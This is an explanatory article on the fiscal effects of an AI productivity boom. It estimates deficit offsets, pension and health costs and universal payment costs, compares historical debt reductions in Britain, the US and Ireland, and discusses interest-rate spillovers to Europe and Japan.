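The traditional boom gives the best result. The government runs a primary surplus, and the annual deficit is about $2.2 trillion smaller in 2036.

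Harris and colleagues say the boom would cut the deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP, and also that it would take the deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, a cut of only 4 points. The first cut is measured from the deficit of just under 7 percent that Third Way projects for 2036 without a boom, and the second from today's deficit of about 6 percent. The $2.2 trillion gain is consistent with the 5-point cut, since it is about 4.8 percent of the roughly $46 trillion GDP projected for 2036.

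This gain is much larger than other studies find. Elmendorf and colleagues calculated that an extra half point of productivity growth a year for a decade would lower the annual deficit by 1.2 percent of GDP. At that rate, a 4.8-point gain would require about two extra points of growth a year, more than even a strong AI productivity boom would add.

### What would take back half of the gain?

The table lists the five offsets. Except for the shift to capital, the sizes in the middle column come from Bove (2026), *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. The last column converts the sizes to approximate shares of GDP.

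| Offset | Size | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 | 0.4% of GDP |
| Lower labor force participation | 6 million fewer people working by 2036 | 0.1% to 0.8% of GDP |
| Income moves from wages to capital | all gains go to capital owners | up to 1.8% of GDP |
| Higher interest rates | $60 billion more in interest by 2036 | 0.1% of GDP |
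| Defense | more than $350 billion over ten years | 0.1% of GDP |

The first two conversions use figures from the Budget Lab at Yale, which puts federal spending at $42,400 a year for the average retiree and $5,500 for the average unemployed worker. The lower cost for displaced workers assumes each receives $5,500, and the higher assumes $42,400. The figure for capital is double an estimate by Dynan and colleagues, because the boom in the Brookings paper seems to be about twice as strong as theirs.

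Together these costs total 2.5 to 3.2 percent of GDP. That is close to the result Pringle reports from the paper, in which the offsets cancel half to two-thirds of the improvement. The largest item is probably lost tax revenue. The other four total 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP, depending almost entirely on how generously Congress treats people who lose their jobs.

The interest estimate looks low. If the debt reached 120 percent of GDP in 2036, as CBO projects, $60 billion would correspond to the average interest rate rising by only about 0.1 percentage points. Under CBO's rule that interest rates rise about as much as productivity growth, a boom this strong would raise rates enough to add several hundred billion dollars a year in interest. But the government would also have borrowed trillions of dollars less by then, and the interest saved may explain the low estimate.

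The defense estimate assumes an arms race, in which rival countries spend more on their militaries to keep up with American AI and the United States responds. The cost of this race depends little on how fast the US economy grows. The same may be true of the cost of longer lives, since better medicine could arrive without a broad productivity boom.

These costs would therefore matter more in a weaker boom. One extra percentage point of productivity growth would lower the 2036 deficit by about 2.4 percent of GDP. If the four spending items stayed at the top of their range and all the gains went to capital, the offsets would come to about 2.3 percent of GDP and cancel almost all of that reduction.

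In the stronger boom that Harris and colleagues study, between a third and a half of the improvement would remain, leaving a 2036 deficit of 4.4 to 5.2 percent of GDP. With debt at 110 percent of GDP and nominal growth of 5 percent a year, that deficit would hold the debt ratio roughly steady or lower it slightly. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable does.

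### Supporting people who lose their jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale examined displaced workers more closely in *What Might AI Adoption Mean for the Fiscal and Economic Outlook?*, published in May 2026. In its AI scenarios, productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years. The table shows the debt ratios that Axios reports.

| Scenario | Debt ratio in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No AI boom | 118% |
| Boom, and displaced workers find new jobs | 100.3% |
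| Boom with fewer people working, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | about 108% |
| Boom with fewer people working, about $42,400 a year for each | 112% |

Even if the government gave displaced workers no additional support, the debt ratio would still reach about 107 percent, because people without jobs produce less and pay less tax. Raising support from $5,500 to $42,400 per person adds about 4 points to the ratio. At the same rate, the first $5,500 adds only about 0.6 points. These estimates do not support Angelo's conclusion from the study that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if the government gave no additional support.

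Most of the damage therefore comes from the lost work. A retraining program that cost $5,500 a year per person would pay for itself if it returned a modest share of displaced workers to jobs. Even with generous support, the debt ratio is 6 points lower than without the boom.

Filiz Unsal, an economist at the OECD, told Reuters that if an AI boom increased employment, government debt across member countries would be about 140 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of about 150 percent (*Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*). That would still be well above today's 110 percent.

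Both studies assume fairly limited job losses. Paying 6 million people $42,400 a year would cost 0.8 percent of today's GDP. If AI displaced ten times as many people, the same support would cost 8 percent, more than the current federal deficit.

### Pensions when wages rise and when they don't

Social Security accounts for about a fifth of federal spending. Smetters argues that growth would hardly reduce its cost because new benefits follow wages, but this applies only if growth raises wages. If AI raised GDP but had no effect on wages, new retirees would receive no more than they would without AI.

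The table compares the two cases, assuming that Social Security costs 5 percent of GDP without a boom and that GDP after 30 years is 16 percent higher with a boom than without one. If wages rise, benefits catch up only partly, because they follow prices after a person retires.

| Outcome after 30 years | Increase in Social Security spending | Cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | none | 5.0% |
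| Boom, and wages rise with GDP | 13% | 4.9% |
| Boom, and wages stay on their old path | none | 4.3% |

Social Security would thus become noticeably cheaper relative to GDP only if workers gained nothing from AI. But in that case payroll taxes, which pay for most of the program, would also stop growing with the economy. If wages stayed on their old path while GDP rose by 16 percent, payroll taxes would fall from about 5.5 percent of GDP now to about 4.7 percent, and the loss would cancel the saving on pensions.

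A boom without wage growth would also not help the Social Security trust fund, which Bove reports is on course to run out in 2032. Congress would have to close the shortfall by taxing other income, borrowing or cutting benefits. Retirees would keep up with workers, but both groups would fall behind the owners of capital.

Unsal thinks wage growth is more likely if AI doesn't increase employment. If an AI boom drew many more people into work, the government might spend less on displaced workers, and wage-linked pensions might also rise less because wages would be less likely to grow.

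### Why public services become more expensive

Rising wages also increase the cost of services that governments provide or pay for. For example, a school and a software company may hire from the same pool of graduates. If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, the software company can afford to pay more. The school then has to raise its salaries too or lose teachers, even though each teacher still has a class of 25. As a result, the same education costs more per child.

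Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. It affects nursing, policing and care for older people in the same way.

The effect on spending depends on how much of a service's cost is wages and how much AI helps the people who provide it. Suppose a service costs $100, of which $70 is wages, and wages across the economy rise by 10 percent.

| Effect of AI on the service | New cost |
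|---|---|
| Staff need as many hours as before | $107 |
| Staff need 9% fewer hours | $100 |
| Staff need 25% fewer hours | $88 |

AI would have to save about 9 percent of staff time just to keep the cost of public services from rising. They would become cheaper only if AI improved them faster than it raised wages elsewhere.

The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) includes a model that assumes productivity growth rises from 1.8 to 2.7 percent a year in the broader economy but stays very low in health care, which the article describes as slow to adopt AI. The table shows the results for 2035.

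| Result in 2035 | Productivity growth of 1.8% | Productivity growth of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $102,000 | $110,000 |
| Annual rise in health care prices relative to other prices | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Health spending, share of GDP | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Real interest rate on government debt | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Federal deficit, share of GDP | 7.2% | 7.9% |

In this article, the boom makes the deficit larger, the opposite of what Harris and colleagues find. The article attributes the larger deficit to health care and interest rates, and interest probably matters more. Government pays for about half of health spending, so its additional health costs are only about 0.35 percent of GDP. An extra half percentage point of interest on a debt somewhat larger than GDP would cost up to 0.6 percent of GDP.

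Those two costs exceed the 0.7-point rise in the deficit, so the rest of the budget hardly improves in this model. The rest of the budget improves a great deal in CBO's projections, because much other spending grows more slowly than GDP. The article's warning about health care prices is reasonable, but its conclusion that growth would worsen the deficit also depends on Congress letting most other spending grow as fast as the economy.

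### Could AI make health care cheaper?

Public spending on health care is the product of three numbers:

spending = people covered × care per person × price of care

AI could lower the price of care but increase how much of it people use. Faster diagnosis and automatic record-keeping would save staff time. But cheap tests could find more conditions to treat, and patients who survive an illness go on using health care for years. Bove mentions that the use of a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was associated with 17 percent lower mortality.

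Suppose AI reduces the price of care by 10 percent and increases the number of people covered by 4 percent. Total spending falls by about 2 percent if each person uses 5 percent more care (1.04 × 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.98), but rises by about 8 percent if each uses 15 percent more.

In *The Fiscal Frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) made an early attempt to estimate these effects over 20 years. They combined different assumptions about mortality, the price of care, demand for care and productivity in the wider economy. Depending on the combination, AI would increase the annual deficit in 2044 by up to 1 percent of GDP or reduce it by up to 1.5 percent of GDP, which is about a fifth of that year's deficit.

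In a revised version, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) left out the wider productivity gains and considered only federal programs for older people. Their estimates then ranged from an increase of 1.63 percent of GDP to a decrease of 0.82 percent. Without faster growth to pay for it, better medicine could easily cost the government more than it saved.

The 2024 paper also notes that healthier people could work longer, which would offset some of the cost. Someone who lives two years longer and works for one of them pays an extra year of taxes. But under current rules, people can claim Social Security at the same ages however long they live, so the government can't count on them to retire later.

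Administration is a more promising place to save. Bove reports that it accounts for a quarter of spending in health programs. Health care now costs 18.3 percent of GDP, according to the Washington Examiner, and government pays for about half, so public spending on health administration may be around 2.3 percent of GDP. If AI halved that, governments would save about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, enough to cover most of the new spending in the Brookings paper. Part of the savings would go to state governments, which share the cost of Medicaid.

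However, private hospitals and insurance companies do much of this paperwork. The government would save money only if it paid them less as their costs fell. Otherwise the savings would become profit, and the government would recover only a fraction of that in tax.

AI could also cut administrative costs in other public agencies. Third Way expects some efficiency gains but warns that widespread job losses could cancel the benefit to the budget.

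### What a universal payment would cost

If AI displaced a large share of workers, governments might replace targeted support with regular payments to everyone. Angelo notes that people as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman have proposed ways to support displaced workers.

US GDP per person is about $87,000, according to the Washington Examiner, so paying every resident $1,000 a month ($12,000 a year) would cost 13.8 percent of GDP. Paying only adults, who are about 78 percent of the population, would cost 10.8 percent. Total federal revenue is currently about 17 percent of GDP.

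The net cost would be lower, because the government could tax the payment and let it replace some existing benefits. The table shows one possible design. About a fifth of Americans receive Social Security, and the payment replaces the first $12,000 of their benefits, so it costs nothing extra for them. Everyone else pays an average of 15 percent income tax on it. The payment also replaces other benefits worth 1 percent of GDP. Both that figure and the tax rate are assumptions.

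| Step | Cost of paying everyone | Cost of paying adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | 13.8% of GDP | 10.8% of GDP |
| Payment replaces part of Social Security | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Recipients pay income tax on it | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Payment replaces other benefits worth 1% of GDP | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| Higher taxes take it back from the richer half of the remaining recipients | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The last step makes the largest difference after the payment has replaced existing benefits. It would raise taxes on half of the recipients, though most of them would end up about as well off as before. Without it, even the adults-only version would more than triple today's primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP.

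A productivity boom would not raise enough revenue to pay for most of these versions. Riedl (Reason, 2026) estimates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise only $143 billion in 2028, rising to 1.8 percent of GDP in 2036. By then, the revenue would cover about a fifth of the bill for a version with a net cost of 8.4 percent of GDP, or three-quarters for one with a net cost of 2.4 percent. The government would also have to pay the full amount from the start, while the revenue would take a decade to build up.

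Growth would make a payment that rose only with prices more affordable over time. In the Washington Examiner's model, GDP per person reaches $110,000 in 2035 with the boom and $102,000 without it. The payment's gross cost that year would be 10.9 percent of GDP with the boom and 11.8 percent without it.

Transformative growth could pay for the whole program. If GDP grew by 10 percent a year for ten years, it would reach 2.6 times its current size. The next table compares the extra revenue, at different tax rates on the new income, with the gross cost of paying everyone. It measures both against today's GDP and assumes that the population stays the same and the payment rises only with prices.

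| Tax rate on additional income | Extra revenue after ten years | Left after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 41% of today's GDP | 27% |
| 15% | 24% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% | 2% |
| 6% | 10% | −4% |

At a tax rate of 15 percent, the government could make the payment without cutting any existing program and still have enough left to eliminate its primary deficit, if its other spending rose only with prices. At 10 percent, the money left over would not quite cover today's primary deficit, and at 6 percent, the payment would add to the debt.

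People might not accept a fixed $1,000 a month while the economy more than doubled, especially if few still had jobs. If Congress raised the payment in line with GDP, it would cost 36 percent of today's GDP after ten years. Of the four tax rates, only the 25.9 percent rate would bring in enough to cover that.

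## Did earlier productivity booms pay down government debt?

Earlier productivity booms helped governments lower their debt ratios, but so did years of primary surpluses, both in nineteenth-century Britain and in the United States after 1945 and in the 1990s. Surprise inflation and artificially low interest rates also removed much of the American debt burden after 1945.

The table compares the three episodes. The British figures come from *Reducing High Public Debt Ratios* (Crafts, 2014). The postwar American figures come mainly from *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (Acalin and Ball, 2023), and those for the 1990s come mainly from *Interest rate risk and other determinants of post WWII U.S. government debt/GDP* (Hall and Sargent, 2010). Some of the averages are rough calculations.

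| | Britain, 1831–1913 | United States, 1946–1974 | United States, 1993–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, start and end | 158% to 25% | 106% to 23% | 48% to 29% |
| Real growth a year | 2.0% | about 3.5% | about 3.7% |
| Real interest rate paid | 3.9% | close to zero | about 4% |
| Inflation | close to zero | about 3% | about 2% |
| Average primary surplus | 2.9% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP | 2.0% of GDP |
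| Effect of primary surpluses on the ratio | −232 points | −30 points | −16 points |
| Effect of the interest-growth gap | +143 points | −48 points | −4 points |
| Other changes and measurement errors | −44 points | −5 points | none |

### Britain after the Napoleonic Wars

Britain ended the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 with a debt of more than 200 percent of GDP, according to the Economics Observatory. The Cato Institute puts the peak at around 260 percent in 1819. Nobody measured GDP at the time, so estimates for those years vary. Crafts starts in 1831, when annual figures become available.

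Britain was industrializing, yet interest on the debt usually outpaced growth.

| Period | Real growth | Real interest rate | Primary surplus, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1850 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 1851–1870 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1871–1900 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 1901–1913 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 1.3% |

Economic growth kept up with interest on government debt only in the 1850s and 1860s. In the two decades before that, steam power's boost to productivity closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the two. Prices were also falling by about 1 percent a year, which made the debt harder to repay.

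Crafts's figures imply that without primary surpluses after 1830, the debt ratio would have reached about 480 percent by 1900, even if lenders had never raised their rates.

The historian Duncan Needham argues instead that economic growth reduced the debt burden in the nineteenth century. The Cato Institute notes that Britain still owed £650 million in 1914, and that the debt had become small relative to the economy mainly because of growth.

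The two accounts are compatible. Suppose a government owes £100 at 4 percent interest, in an economy of £100 that grows by 2 percent a year. If it collects £4 more in taxes than it spends on everything except interest, it can pay the interest and still owe £100. The economy grows to £102, so the ratio of debt to GDP falls to about 98 percent. Without the £4 surplus, the debt grows to £104 and the ratio rises to about 102 percent. Growth is the same in both cases, but the ratio falls only in the one where taxpayers cover the interest.

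British politics made paying down debt easier than it would be today. Crafts notes that only about 6 percent of adults could vote before the reform of 1867, and that social spending was only 4.7 percent of GDP even in 1913. Governments followed a strict convention of balancing the budget and missed that target by more than 1 percent of GDP in only six years.

Britain tried the same approach after the First World War, and it failed. Primary surpluses averaged 6.2 percent of GDP from 1921 to 1938, twice the earlier average, but the debt ratio fell only from 147 percent to 144 percent over the period. Prices fell by more than 10 percent in 1921 and by 16 percent in 1922, so the real interest rate rose sharply. Those price falls came with recession and the attempt to return to the gold standard, and were not caused by the kind of abundance of goods that Elon Musk expects from AI.

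### The United States after the Second World War

The best-known example of a country growing out of its debt is the United States after 1945. Hall and Sargent measured the debt at market prices and found that it fell from 97 percent of GDP in 1945 to 17 percent in 1974. They attribute 32 points of the fall to growth, 35 to primary surpluses and 16 to inflation that left bondholders with negative real returns. These sum to 83 points rather than the actual 80 because the method is approximate.

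Acalin and Ball asked how far the debt-to-GDP ratio would have fallen if the government had paid normal interest rates and run no primary surpluses. Actual rates were far from normal because the Federal Reserve capped yields from 1942 to 1951 by offering to buy any amount of government debt at set rates, ranging from 0.375 percent on short-term bills to 2.5 percent on 30-year bonds. After wartime price controls ended in 1946, inflation averaged 7.1 percent a year through mid-1951. Inflation surprised lenders again in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

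To remove these effects, Acalin and Ball worked out when the government had issued the bonds outstanding in each year. They adjusted the interest rates on bonds issued after 1951 for the difference between actual inflation and the inflation forecasters had expected at the time. For bonds issued under the cap, they substituted the average real rates of the following decade, such as 2.5 percent on ten-year bonds. They then recalculated the debt without changing GDP.

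| Scenario | Debt ratio in 1974 |
|---|---|
| Actual history | 23% |
| No primary surpluses | 40% |
| No capped rates or surprise inflation | 51% |
| None of these | 74% |

In the last scenario, growth at normal interest rates lowers the ratio by 32 points instead of 83. The ratio starts to rise again in 1980 and reaches 84 percent in 2022, even with a primary balance of zero throughout, because growth slowed and the normal real interest rate rose.

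A second calculation in the same study attributes 36 of the 48 points from the gap between interest and growth rates to distorted interest rates, and only 12 to growth above normal rates. The growth figure is lower than the 32 points in the first calculation because the second applies growth to the actual debt, which was shrinking quickly for other reasons, and growth removes fewer points from a smaller debt.

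Surprise inflation did much to reduce the debt in the 1940s because the government had borrowed for long periods. Hall and Sargent estimate that the average maturity of marketable debt fell from about seven years after the war to two years in the mid-1970s. By then, inflation could do little to reduce it, partly because a law barred the Treasury from issuing long-term bonds that paid more than 4.25 percent.

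Inflation has limits as a way to reduce debt in other countries too. *Up and away?* (Eichengreen and Esteves, 2022) studied debt reductions in 183 countries over 220 years. Moderate inflation often helped, but governments succeeded less often when inflation was high, because interest rates soon caught up.

### The computer boom of the 1990s

US productivity growth rose from about 1.4 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.7 percent in the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the debt ratio fell by 19.7 percentage points. Hall and Sargent attribute 15.9 of these points to primary surpluses. Growth removed another 12.2, but real returns to bondholders added back 8.4.

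Much of the budget improvement began before the boom. The 1990 budget law raised taxes, capped the spending that Congress sets each year, and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The 1993 law raised the top income tax rate to 39.6 percent. Defense spending also fell after the Cold War, from about 5 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000.

The boom also helped raise federal revenue from about 17 percent of GDP in 1993 to about 20 percent in 2000, as the stock market soared and people paid more tax on capital gains and stock options. CBO expects revenue to barely rise as a share of GDP in an ordinary productivity boom. Part of the 1990s increase depended on stock prices, which began to fall in 2000.

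In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. Fed chair Alan Greenspan told Congress that the government might soon run out of debt to repay, and supported tax cuts. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The difference between forecast and outcome was equal to about three-quarters of 2011 GDP.

Bales blames tax cuts, two wars, the financial crisis and the pandemic for the forecast's failure. The pandemic came too late to affect the ten years it covered, but the recession and stock market slump of the early 2000s reduced revenue from the start. By 2004 revenue had fallen to about 16 percent of GDP.

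The debt ratio had returned to 49 percent by 2009, slightly above its level in 1993. Hall and Sargent find that primary deficits account for essentially all of the increase after 2001. Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2005, so the budget gains disappeared while the technology boom was still under way.

### Ireland's boom and its misleading GDP

Ireland's economy grew by about 6 percent a year from 1987 to 2007, closer to transformative growth than any of the American booms. Foreign companies, many of them American technology and drug firms, built factories and offices there, and Ireland caught up with richer countries. Its gross debt fell from about 110 percent of GDP to 25 percent.

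Growth alone could hardly have reduced Ireland's debt ratio this much. If the primary balance had been zero, nominal growth would have had to exceed the interest rate by about 8 percentage points every year for 20 years. Ireland also ran large primary surpluses, which averaged 5.4 percent of GDP in its best five-year period since 1980, according to Crafts's data.

Ireland also benefited from adopting the euro in 1999. The European Central Bank then set interest rates for the whole euro area, so they did not rise to match Irish growth. Low rates helped reduce the government's interest bill, but they also fed a property bubble. When the bubble burst, tax revenue from property collapsed and the government rescued the banks. Gross debt rose to 123 percent of GDP by 2013, higher than before the boom.

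Ireland's later experience shows that GDP growth can be misleading. In 2015 its GDP rose by about 25 percent, mostly because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to Irish subsidiaries. The ratio of debt to GDP fell from about 104 to 77 percent that year, although the government owed almost as many euros as before.

Corporate tax receipts rose sharply, but total tax revenue grew much more slowly than GDP. Irish statisticians now publish a modified measure of national income that excludes much of the activity that benefits only foreign owners. Ireland's debt was still more than 120 percent of that measure in 2015. If an AI company moved ownership of its models to a small country, that country's debt ratio could fall in the same way without the debt becoming much easier to repay.

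### Does this accounting give growth too little credit?

These calculations treat primary surpluses as separate from growth, but growth helps create them. A larger economy brings in more tax revenue, and governments find it easier to restrain spending when incomes are rising.

Dynan and colleagues project a half-point productivity boom in which 32 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from changes in spending and revenue relative to GDP. Historians using the usual method in 2056 would attribute those 32 points to the primary balance, even though the boom made them possible.

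*The Historical Importance of Growth and Inflation in Reducing High UK Public Debt Ratios* counts growth's effect on the British budget and finds that growth mattered more than earlier research had recognized, especially after the Second World War. *Drivers of public debt reductions* (2025) examines 34 episodes in OECD countries since the late 1970s and finds that debt ratios fell mainly because of favorable economic conditions. These conditions raised GDP and improved the primary balance at the same time.

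The usual method already attributes a substantial part of debt reduction to growth in some periods. The Economics Observatory describes a study of 61 debt reductions in advanced economies between 1880 and 2007, which lowered the ratio of debt to GDP by 38 percentage points on average. Primary surpluses contributed 21.5 points, and growth above interest rates contributed 19.5. The gap between growth and interest rates mattered most between 1945 and 1970, when many governments held interest rates down. In Britain, it took 73 points off the debt ratio between 1950 and 1970, compared with 49 points from surpluses.

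The corrected studies make growth look more useful, but they don't remove the need for restraint, as the American tax cuts after 2001 showed.

### What happened to real interest rates

Real interest rates did not consistently rise and fall with growth in these episodes. The British government paid a real rate of 2.9 percent in the 1860s, when growth was fastest, and 4.7 percent in the 1880s, when it was slowest. In the United States, Acalin and Ball's undistorted real rate averaged 2.3 percent from 1947 to 1979, when growth averaged 3.5 percent. From 1980 to 2022 the rate averaged 2.8 percent, although average growth slowed to 2.6 percent.

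This does not disprove the Ramsey rule, under which faster growth raises interest rates. The British figures show what the government paid on its existing debt, so they depend heavily on inflation after it borrowed. Other factors also affected rates in both countries. But the record gives little support to any fixed rule about how much AI would raise rates.

The 1990s are the closest parallel to an AI boom, and real rates were fairly high. Bales notes that Fed chair Kevin Warsh compares AI with the late 1990s, when Greenspan resisted calls to raise rates despite a booming economy. But rates were not low by later standards. From 1995 to 2000 the Fed's main rate was between 4.75 and 6.5 percent, while inflation was mostly between 2 and 3 percent. Investors' real returns on marketable US debt, including gains in bond prices, were slightly higher than economic growth.

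Acalin and Ball's results also weaken Blanchard's claim that interest rates have usually been below growth rates. They find that since 1979 the US government has, on average, paid an interest rate above the growth rate. Blanchard used current market yields and subtracted the taxes that investors pay on interest. For much of this period, market yields were lower than the average rate on existing debt, because rates were falling and the government was still paying higher rates on older bonds. Today market yields are above the average rate.

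### How long the gains took

The delay between an invention and its effect on productivity matters more when a government is already running deficits. The table shows how much the United States would owe if AI took as long to affect productivity as earlier technologies did, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The dates for earlier technologies come from Bales, and the debt ratios follow CBO's baseline.

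| Technology | Delay before large gains | US debt ratio when an AI boom began |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, from 1973 | about 22 years | about 140% |
| Electricity, from 1890 | 30 to 40 years | more than 160% |
| Steam engine, from 1769 | 60 to 80 years | beyond CBO's projections |

The eventual productivity gains could be large. In American factories, productivity growth rose from less than 1 percent a year between 1890 and 1910 to more than 5 percent in the 1920s. But even if AI spreads faster than electricity did, the US debt ratio would rise by about 19 percentage points in CBO's baseline if the boom didn't come until 2036.

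Britain could wait for steam power to raise growth because it was already running surpluses. The United States now has a primary deficit, so each year of delay adds to the debt that an AI boom would have to reduce.

### What would be different with AI

Suppose AI returned growth to the 3.5 percent a year of the postwar decades, and the government paid the undistorted real interest rate of 2.3 percent. The table shows what would happen to US debt over 28 years, the length of the postwar episode, starting from 101 percent of GDP.

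| Primary balance | Debt ratio after 28 years |
|---|---|
| Deficit of 2.6% of GDP, as today | 135% |
| Zero | 73% |
| Surplus of 1.1% of GDP, the postwar average | 46% |

Growth like that of the postwar years would not stop the debt ratio from rising unless the primary deficit shrank. The gap between growth and interest rates might also be less favorable with AI than it was then, because part of postwar growth came from a population that was increasing by about 1.5 percent a year. Under the Ramsey rule, population growth does not push up interest rates, but growth from AI would.

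Cutting the deficit would also be harder than in the past. Britain after 1815 and the United States after 1945 had borrowed to fight wars, and their spending fell when the wars ended. The end of the Cold War gave the United States a smaller saving in the 1990s. Today much of the pressure on the budget comes from pensions and health care for an aging population.

The most important difference between earlier booms and AI-driven growth may be what happens to wages. British wages lagged behind output early in the Industrial Revolution but rose strongly in the second half of the nineteenth century. In the United States, the labor share stayed fairly steady throughout the postwar boom, so pay and the income and payroll taxes on it grew roughly as fast as the economy. Victorian Britain relied heavily on taxes on goods such as tea, sugar and alcohol, but that revenue also depended on workers being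 able to afford them.

AI could break this pattern by sending most of the gains to owners of capital. In the one-point productivity boom that Dynan and colleagues studied, that shift eventually costs the government 2.8 percent of GDP a year. A loss of that size would have turned the average postwar surplus of 1.1 percent of GDP into a deficit of 1.7 percent.

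## Which countries could face higher interest rates without faster growth?

An AI boom in the United States could make government debt harder to sustain in countries that use AI less. Investors move money across borders, so if American companies offer higher returns, governments elsewhere have to pay more to borrow. The extra growth spreads less easily because it depends on how widely a country's businesses use AI and on who owns the technology.

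Silicon Continent calls this outcome "r without g" and argues that Europe is especially at risk. The newsletter starts from the asset model of Auclert and colleagues, in which AI raises both interest rates and growth in the United States. Europe would import the higher rates through bond markets but might miss the growth, as it largely did with earlier information technology. Reorganizing a business around new software often means moving or dismissing workers. The newsletter cites research suggesting that companies in countries with strict job protection avoided the industries where this happened most.

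Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, says in *AI and the euro area economy* that faster productivity growth abroad would lead the euro area to invest less at home, save more and send the difference overseas. Neutral interest rates have risen in many countries since 2020, which suggests that they move together, although AI doesn't seem to have caused that rise.

### What one extra point of interest would cost

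Suppose a country's economy grows by 1 percent a year and its government pays a real interest rate of 1 percent. Because the two rates are equal, a primary balance of zero keeps the debt ratio steady. A boom abroad then raises the government's interest rate to 2 percent, while growth stays at 1 percent. The table shows the effect once the new rate applies to all of the debt.

| Debt ratio | Primary surplus needed to hold it steady | Debt ratio after 20 years with no surplus |
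|---|---|---|
| 110% | 1.1% of GDP | 134% |
| 120% | 1.2% of GDP | 146% |
| 140% | 1.4% of GDP | 170% |

Silicon Continent makes the same calculation for France, with debt of 113 percent of GDP, and Italy, with 135 percent. France would need permanent tax increases or spending cuts of about 1 percent of GDP, and Italy 1.3 percent.

These figures make the pessimistic assumptions that European rates rise by one percentage point and that Europe gets no extra growth. Interest rates depend on saving and investment around the world, so a boom limited to the United States would raise them less than a boom everywhere. Investors would also accept a lower rate on euro bonds if they expected the euro to rise against the dollar. The next table shows how much Italy would have to improve its primary balance under milder assumptions.

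| Extra growth in Italy | Interest rate rises by 0.5 points | Interest rate rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% of GDP | 1.3% of GDP |
| 0.5 points a year | none | 0.7% of GDP |
| 1 point a year | could run a balance 0.7% of GDP lower | none |

### How much growth would other countries get?

The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of large economies. It applies Acemoglu's method to each industry, using an average productivity gain of 30 percent on the tasks where firms use AI. If AI could help with 40 percent of tasks and 40 percent of firms used it, productivity would rise by 4.8 percent over ten years, or just under half a percentage point a year. If half as many firms used AI, the gain would be half as large.

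The projected share of firms using AI in their core business by 2034 is 30 to 60 percent in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. The industries most open to AI, including finance, software and professional services, make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23 percent of Britain's, but only about 15 percent of Italy's and Japan's.

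| Forecaster | Economy | Extra productivity growth a year from AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | United States and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| OECD | Italy and Japan | 0.2 to 0.8 points |
| European Central Bank | Euro area | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | Britain | 0.2 points, with a range from under 0.1 to 0.8 |

The European figure covers only total factor productivity. The OECD figures are for output per hour, which also rises when companies invest more, so they tend to be higher. The last row comes from *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster. Its central estimate is half the OECD's lowest estimate for Britain, so it is far from certain that Britain would keep up with the United States.

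The OECD estimates that an AI boom would lower average government debt across its member countries in 2036 to about 140 percent of GDP, from about 150 percent without the boom. But productivity gains in Italy and Japan could be half as large as in the United States, according to Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*. If AI lowered Italy's debt ratio by half the OECD average, the reduction would be about 5 points. A one-point rise in interest rates would add about 7 points over the same ten years, even though Italy would refinance its old bonds gradually.

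Timing is another problem. Reuters reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects AI to have no major effect on public finances by the end of the decade. Christian Keller, an economist at Barclays, warns that a recession could make investors nervous about government debt before the AI boom arrives.

Aging will also hold back growth in Europe. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* projects that the continent's working-age population will shrink by 2 million a year from 2040. If about 240 million people were of working age then, this decline would subtract roughly 0.8 percentage points a year from growth. The productivity gains that Lane reports would offset a quarter to a half of that. European growth could therefore be slower than today even with AI, while pension and health costs rise.

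### Italy, France, Britain and Japan

Refinancing at higher rates has already raised the world's public interest payments from 2 to nearly 3 percent of GDP in four years, according to the IMF. The next table shows estimates of how much a further one-percentage-point rise in market rates would cost four governments as their old bonds fall due. The maturities are approximate. The figures are for gross debt in Italy, France and Japan, and net debt in Britain.

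| Country | Debt, share of GDP | Average maturity | Extra interest after five years | Extra interest eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 135% | 7 years | 0.7% of GDP | 1.3% of GDP |
| France | 113% | 8.5 years | 0.5% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |
| Britain | 94% | 14 years | 0.3% of GDP | 0.9% of GDP |
| Japan | about 230% | 9.5 years | 1.0% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |

Britain and Japan would probably feel the increase sooner than this, because their central banks, like the Federal Reserve, pay short-term rates on the reserves they created to buy government bonds.

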